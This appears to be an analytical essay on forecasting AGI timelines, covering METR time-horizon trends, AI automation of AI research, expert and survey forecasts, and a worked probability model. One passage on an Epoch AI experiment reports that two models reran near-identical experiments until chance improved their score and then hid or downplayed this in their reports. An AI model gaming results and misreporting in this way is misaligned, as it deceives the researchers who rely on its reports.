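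Some insiders foresaw the method, but the main quantitative forecasts did not include it. Cotra's model had no input for the computation a model uses while answering. Knowing about the method also did not make its effect easy to predict. Greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and thought such progress might mean a time horizon of eight hours by August. Growth did speed up, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of only about two hours and 17 minutes.

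Astral Codex Ten treats reasoning models as a refinement rather than a breakthrough, a modest bend in a smooth curve. A forecaster in 2020 would probably have called reasoning an idea that AI still lacked, but on a chart of algorithmic progress it looks in hindsight like another few months of the trend. Progress in the chip industry was similarly steady, although few people could have said which technique would produce it.

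### Can AI find the missing ideas?

If AI can do AI research, it may supply whatever is missing from the engineering path. Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. That forecast has held up fairly well.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows rapid but uneven progress. Agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46%. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Much of the engineering is therefore still difficult for AI.

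The clearest test of whether AI can come up with new research ideas is an Epoch AI experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after allowing for its slower training, and Sol seems to have adapted existing techniques. Fable 5's method did not work.

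Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and hid or played this down in their reports. Newer models that had probably read about the human method still did not fully match it, which suggests that carrying out an idea was also a problem. This is only one research question, though, and most researchers would also fail to invent a notable new method on request.

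Other tests had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports that agents can now make progress on research tasks with easily checked results. When given the central questions of two unpublished papers, the agents completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. But the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

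Faster engineering could still produce ideas indirectly. AI researchers find many methods by trial and error, so an agent that runs ten times as many experiments may help a person discover more. METR's study of Anthropic suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. How much this shortens the wait for a missing idea depends on whether researchers lack time to run experiments or don't know which ones to run. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up on checkable tasks but was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

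### Which AI forecasts now resemble trend forecasts?

Some quantities in AI now have measured trends that a forecaster can extend, much as Moore extended his.

| What someone forecasts | What they can extend | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A model's prediction error | A curve fitted to smaller models | Poor guide to ability |
| Computation and algorithmic efficiency | Several years of measured growth | Depends on spending, and efficiency gains vary by task |
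| Length of checkable software tasks | A trend since 2019 | The growth rate has changed, and models outgrow the tests |
| Quality of work that needs judgment | About a year of ratings | No agreed unit |
| Date of AGI | No direct measure | Unknown threshold, possibly missing ideas |

Many AGI forecasts connect the third row of this table to the last by assuming that AI will take over its own development once its horizon is long enough. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project guessed this would require a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. The dates below extend the trend to a month of work, or about 167 hours, starting in late 2026 from a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks and a three-hour horizon on OpenAI's own work.

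| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| OpenAI's own research tasks | August 2028 | Early 2030 |

These dates differ by almost three years, although they all use the same threshold and assume that exponential growth continues. The choice of tasks matters more here than the choice of growth rate, and forecasters have to choose the tasks by judgment. If AGI also requires an idea that nobody has had, reaching a one-month horizon would not produce it, and forecasters could not use the trend to estimate how much longer it would take.

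## How wide should the range around an AI timeline be?

Two forecasters can extend the same trend to the same threshold and still get dates almost three years apart. Most AGI forecasters use different thresholds, and some doubt that the trend leads to AGI. The forecasts still unresolved in December 2026 give dates from 2027 to the second half of the century.

### The open forecasts

Some of the earliest dates come from AI companies. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Shane Legg, another co-founder, gave a 50% chance by 2028 of "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expected full AGI, which could also invent scientific theories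 or compose symphonies, to follow three to six years later. Legg has since raised his estimate for minimal AGI to a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

The AI Futures Project publishes separate forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. Their first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Commenters on the project's blog quoted Kokotajlo's latest dates and the current median on the forecasting platform Metaculus.

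Surveys give later dates. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the most recent large survey of researchers that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* covers. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AGI. At the sceptical end, *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) sets a demanding definition of AGI and gives it almost no chance of arriving by that year.

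| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI does the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | TED-AI | Median November 2028, 23% by the end of 2027 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, no probability |
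| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | Probably the stricter of its AGI questions, which includes a robotics test | Median February 2033 |
| Researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100. If so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
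| Bouchard, October 2025 | AI matches people in learning from few examples, reliability, adaptability and creativity | Under 0.1% by 2032 |

The LEAP median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%, or half of 80%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. The experts were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives.

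The AI Futures forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, but governments or companies may choose to go slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. If either happened, TED-AI could arrive in 2035 without proving Kokotajlo wrong.

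The State of AI Report's prediction has no such condition, but it also has no definition. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article about how the prediction could be graded, Lee (2026) points out that the report grades its other predictions fairly strictly. Headlines can be vaguer still. According to the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". Someone who thinks the chance of that is 1% and someone who thinks it is 60% could both agree with the headline.

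### How much of the gap comes from definitions?

One way to judge how wide the range should be is to compare one person's dates for different milestones. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt gives a median of early 2031 for when the leading company would do better to fire everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. His median is late 2034 if the test also covers mining, manufacturing, warfare and everything else needed to sustain AI and win wars. Ajeya Cotra's medians for two similar milestones, without the warfare, are early 2030 and mid-2032. Adding physical work makes their dates about two to four years later, compared with Legg's gap of three to six years between minimal and full AGI.

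The wording of a forecasting question can affect the answer more than its substance does. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date partly to the time needed for economic deployment. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from how people react to the words "tasks" and "occupations". This suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind.

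The other test is to compare forecasts that use the same definition. Greenblatt also forecasts TED-AI, and his median is around 2034, about six years after Kokotajlo's. The LEAP experts' date is later still, although their definition requires less ability than TED-AI does. A system can outperform most professionals on most tasks without matching the best experts on nearly all of them. If the experts agreed with Kokotajlo about everything except the definition, their date should be earlier than 2028. The cost limit, the need for a commercial product and the possibility of a deliberate slowdown push it later, but hardly by two decades.

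Even people who use the same model disagree. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland guesses that he and Kokotajlo disagree about when the Automated Coder will arrive largely because their intuitions differ. Kokotajlo feels that recent progress in coding agents leads to it in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer. Differences in definition explain a few years of the spread among people who expect AGI soon, but little of the gap between them and the LEAP panel.

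### An unreliable forecast is no reason to expect a late date

Armstrong and Sotala concluded from the poor record of AI predictions that people should be much less certain about when AI will arrive. Sceptics often conclude instead that AGI must be far off. Bouchard, for example, lists failed predictions about radiologists, self-driving cars and AI-written code as reasons to doubt that AGI is near.

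If a forecaster's method is worthless, only the other evidence is left to go on, and it may point to an early date or a late one. A bad record justifies adding years only when past forecasts were mostly too early, as they have been for fusion plants. AI forecasts have missed in both directions. Simon's forecast for chess was 30 years too early, and researchers' 2016 forecast for publishable theorems was 40 years too late.

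Suppose a forecaster's median for AGI is ten years away, and she thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the wait is within a factor of 1.5 of that. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, she gives AGI a 0.15% chance of arriving within three years and a 0.3% chance of taking more than 30. After reading about past forecasts, she trusts forecasts less, so she widens the factor to 3 and keeps the same median. Her chance of AGI within three years rises to 14%, about 90 times what it was, and her chance of a wait of more than 30 years rises to 16%.

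By the same reasoning, Bouchard is surprisingly confident in giving a probability of 0.1%. Spread evenly over seven years, that is a chance of about one in 7,000 per year, far below the one in 1,000 at the bottom of Davidson's preferred range. Bouchard argues that language models can't become AGI, and that even if researchers found the right approach tomorrow, they could not turn it into AGI within seven years.

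Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that in 2018 hardly anyone took language models seriously, and seven years later they were solving new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Predicting this in 2018 would have sounded absurd. Bouchard answered that those seven years had not produced AGI, so even people who expect it soon must think getting from a first demonstration to AGI takes at least nine years.

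That answers the analogy well, but it doesn't justify the 0.1%. The time needed for a new approach matters only if the current one fails, so Bouchard has to be more than 99.9% sure that it will fail. Part of the evidence has also changed, because language models have proved important theorems since Bouchard wrote in 2025 that they had never produced a novel scientific discovery or theoretical insight.

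In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) argues for wide margins of error without favoring either side. Carlini, a security researcher who was about to join Anthropic, would not have been surprised if language models surpassed experts at most cognitive work within three to five years, or if they plateaued, getting cheaper and better only in ordinary ways. The essay compares the first case to chips, where each generation helped engineers build the next, and the second to NASA, which put people on the Moon 11 years after its founding and then lost its funding.

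Carlini is uncertain mainly because nobody has found a physical law that limits language models. We can explain why a hot air balloon can't reach the Moon, but language models kept passing the limits that people named for them. Carlini still suspected that some obstacle would appear, but admitted to having no idea what it would be. Evidence from the 21 months since then favors the chip story, but doesn't rule out a plateau in 2028.

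### The case for a narrower range

In a July 2026 interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says predictions that deep learning would stall have a terrible record, because researchers got past every named barrier within a couple of years. The strongest remaining candidate for such a barrier is the amount of data that models need, but Kokotajlo thinks this matters less for AI research, where companies can generate huge amounts of data.

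Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected too little. Todd's own trend extrapolations for the end of 2026 were also too low. This is a good reason to move some dates earlier, but not in itself a reason to narrow the range, because a large miss is usually also evidence of how large forecasters' errors can be.

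The AI Futures Project offers a more direct argument. It now estimates the date of the Automated Coder in three ways, by extrapolating METR's time horizon, AI companies' revenue, and the speedup that AI gives to the companies' programmers. A simple version of the third method shows how the calculation works. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19:

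doublings needed = log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 4.2

months needed = 4.2 × 5 = 21

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. But if the current speedup is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the gain must double 8.9 times and the date moves to spring 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people guessed the inputs for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but accept that they may have been biased toward their existing views. One reader pointed out that revenue can rise because of adoption and financing terms even if AI capabilities don't improve. Another argued that speeding up programmers by any amount is different from doing the work without them.

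Kokotajlo's own dates have also moved a lot. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 by January 2026. By August it was back to November 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains part of the reversal. METR's trend had sped up, and Kokotajlo, impressed by one new model, had lowered the time horizon thought necessary for an Automated Coder from three years to one. It is sensible to update on evidence, but someone whose median can move by two years in seven months should be reluctant to publish a range only two or three years wide.

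METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, criticizes the earlier AI Futures model for depending too heavily on time horizons. In that model, changing a single input, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier than the last, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model has eight inputs instead of 33 and leaves out time horizons. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032, and Kwa expects any sensible model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, provided that progress doesn't stall and nobody deliberately slows it.

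A sceptic can accept everything Kwa says about a world without walls and still expect AGI in 2060 if they think a wall is likely. Kwa also doubts that anyone can test the model against past data, since AI did very little AI research before 2025.

Narrow ranges are easier to justify for narrower questions. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well AI did text-based tasks from their occupations. The success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will complete most such tasks with 88–97% success by 2030. That range is only nine points wide, but it applies to work of "minimally sufficient quality" and does not account for the possibility that the trend changes.

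### A worked example

A forecaster can account for the chance that existing methods hit a wall by combining two cases, one in which they are enough for AGI and one in which they are not. Suppose she is writing at the end of 2026 and gives the first case a probability p, using the LEAP panel's definition of AGI. In that case, she estimates that the engineering will take four years. She adds 50% for delays, slightly less than the average for NASA programs that began at readiness level 5, so her median wait is six years. She thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the true wait is within a factor of two of that.

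If ideas are missing, she assumes a 2% chance each year that somebody finds them, and that AGI follows immediately. The 2% is the top of the range that Davidson drew from past attempts at ambitious technologies. For a date t years away,

chance of AGI = p × Φ(ln(t ÷ 6) ÷ ln 2) + (1 − p) × (1 − 0.98^t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The end of 2040 is 14 years away, which makes the first case 89% likely to have produced AGI and the second 25%. With p at 80%, the chance is 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 76%.

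| | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2040 | By the end of 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If existing methods are enough | 28% | 89% | 99% |
| If ideas are missing | 8% | 25% | 50% |
| Mixture with p = 80% | 24% | 76% | 89% |
| Mixture with p = 20% | 12% | 37% | 60% |

These numbers illustrate the method and are not a forecast. Two people who disagree only about p would have medians of about 2034 and 2050. The mixture also produces a wide range even for someone fairly confident. With p at 80%, there is a 10% chance of AGI by mid-2029 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2063.

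To see which input matters most, start with p at 50% and change one input at a time.

| Input | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2040 | By the end of 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, from 20% to 80% | 12% to 24% | 37% to 76% | 60% to 89% |
| Slippage, from 200% to none | 7% to 29% | 42% to 61% | 72% to 75% |
| Yearly chance of finding the ideas, from 0.5% to 5% | 15% to 23% | 48% to 70% | 58% to 91% |

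Slippage is the most important input for the 2030 forecast, and p is the most important for 2040. For 2060, slippage hardly matters, and the yearly chance of finding missing ideas has slightly more effect than p. Other input ranges would change the sizes of these effects, but it makes sense that engineering delays dominate the near term. Debates about whether language models are a dead end may therefore focus on the wrong input for forecasting 2030.

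The example's most doubtful assumption is that the yearly chance stays at 2%. If AI speeds up AI research, the chance of finding missing ideas should rise. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, and superforecasters gave 8%. A forecaster who expects such a speedup could raise the 2% each year, which would move much of the later probability to earlier years.

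### When rocket delays are a poor guide

The 50% slippage in the example comes from spacecraft and may not apply to AI. AI reached the 13 milestones from the 2016 survey, most of them earlier than forecast, with a median error ratio of 1.7. If the forecaster divided her four years by 1.7 instead of adding 50%, the chance of AGI by 2030 with p at 80% would rise from 24% to 64%, a larger change for 2030 than any in the table above.

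Delays in physical projects are a poor guide to delays in work where people can test a design quickly, copy the result for almost nothing and switch methods if the first one fails. Much AI research is like this, since an engineer can try an idea on a small model in days.

But software projects also run late and over budget. In Flyvbjerg and Gardner's collection of projects, information technology projects went 73% over budget on average, compared with 60% for aerospace. AI also depends on data centers, power supplies and chip factories, which can be as late as any other large construction project. And if a definition of AGI includes factory work or a robotics test, the forecast also has to account for the slower progress of physical machines.

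The source of the engineering estimate also matters, because many of today's earliest dates come from company leaders. Todd found that things these leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months, or up to three times as long. Applying the same ratio to Hassabis's two to three years gives a range from late 2028 to late 2035. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds over longer periods, but correcting for it is more useful than either believing the date or ignoring it.

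A forecast of AI's effects should also allow for the time people and organizations take to adapt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organizational change will do more to set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. Their view is compatible with an early date for minimal AGI. A government planning for unemployment would need a later and wider range than one planning for cyberattacks, which don't depend on employers reorganizing.

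### What a useful timeline reports

A timeline should first define its event clearly enough for a stranger to judge whether it has happened. "AGI 2027" doesn't do this. LEAP's definition comes much closer, although people will still argue about whether a system outperforms a very good lawyer on 90% of a lawyer's tasks.

An AI timeline forecast should give probabilities for several dates, including the chance that the event takes longer than a century or never happens. A median alone is not enough for someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI by 2030, because two forecasts with the same median can give very different probabilities for that date. The forecast should also state any conditions, such as no deliberate slowdown, beside these numbers, preferably with an estimate of how likely they are to hold.

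Few published timelines include an estimate of how much they depend on ideas that haven't been discovered yet. A forecaster could provide this in one sentence by giving the probability that existing methods are enough, with one median date if they are and another if they aren't. Readers who disagreed about the probability could then substitute their own. Halstead comes fairly close to doing this. The AI Futures model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035, and Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for factors the model leaves out.

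A timeline needs some predictions that can be checked within a year or two. According to a reader's comment, Kokotajlo's programmer-speedup method gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by November 2026, 50% by October 2027 and 90% by May 2031. The first date has passed without one, which is only slight evidence against the forecast. If May 2031 also passes without one, the forecast will look badly overconfident.

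Sceptics should also set checks on their forecasts. Carlini asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name in advance a specific result that would change their mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that people with long timelines should reconsider if AI completes multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

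The first of these checks needs tighter wording. In spring 2026 Greenblatt reported that AI had done the equivalent of three to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects, after an hour or two of human instructions and with occasional reminders to keep going. The results were easy to verify and the code was poor. Someone with a short timeline could say that this already passes the check, and a sceptic could disagree.
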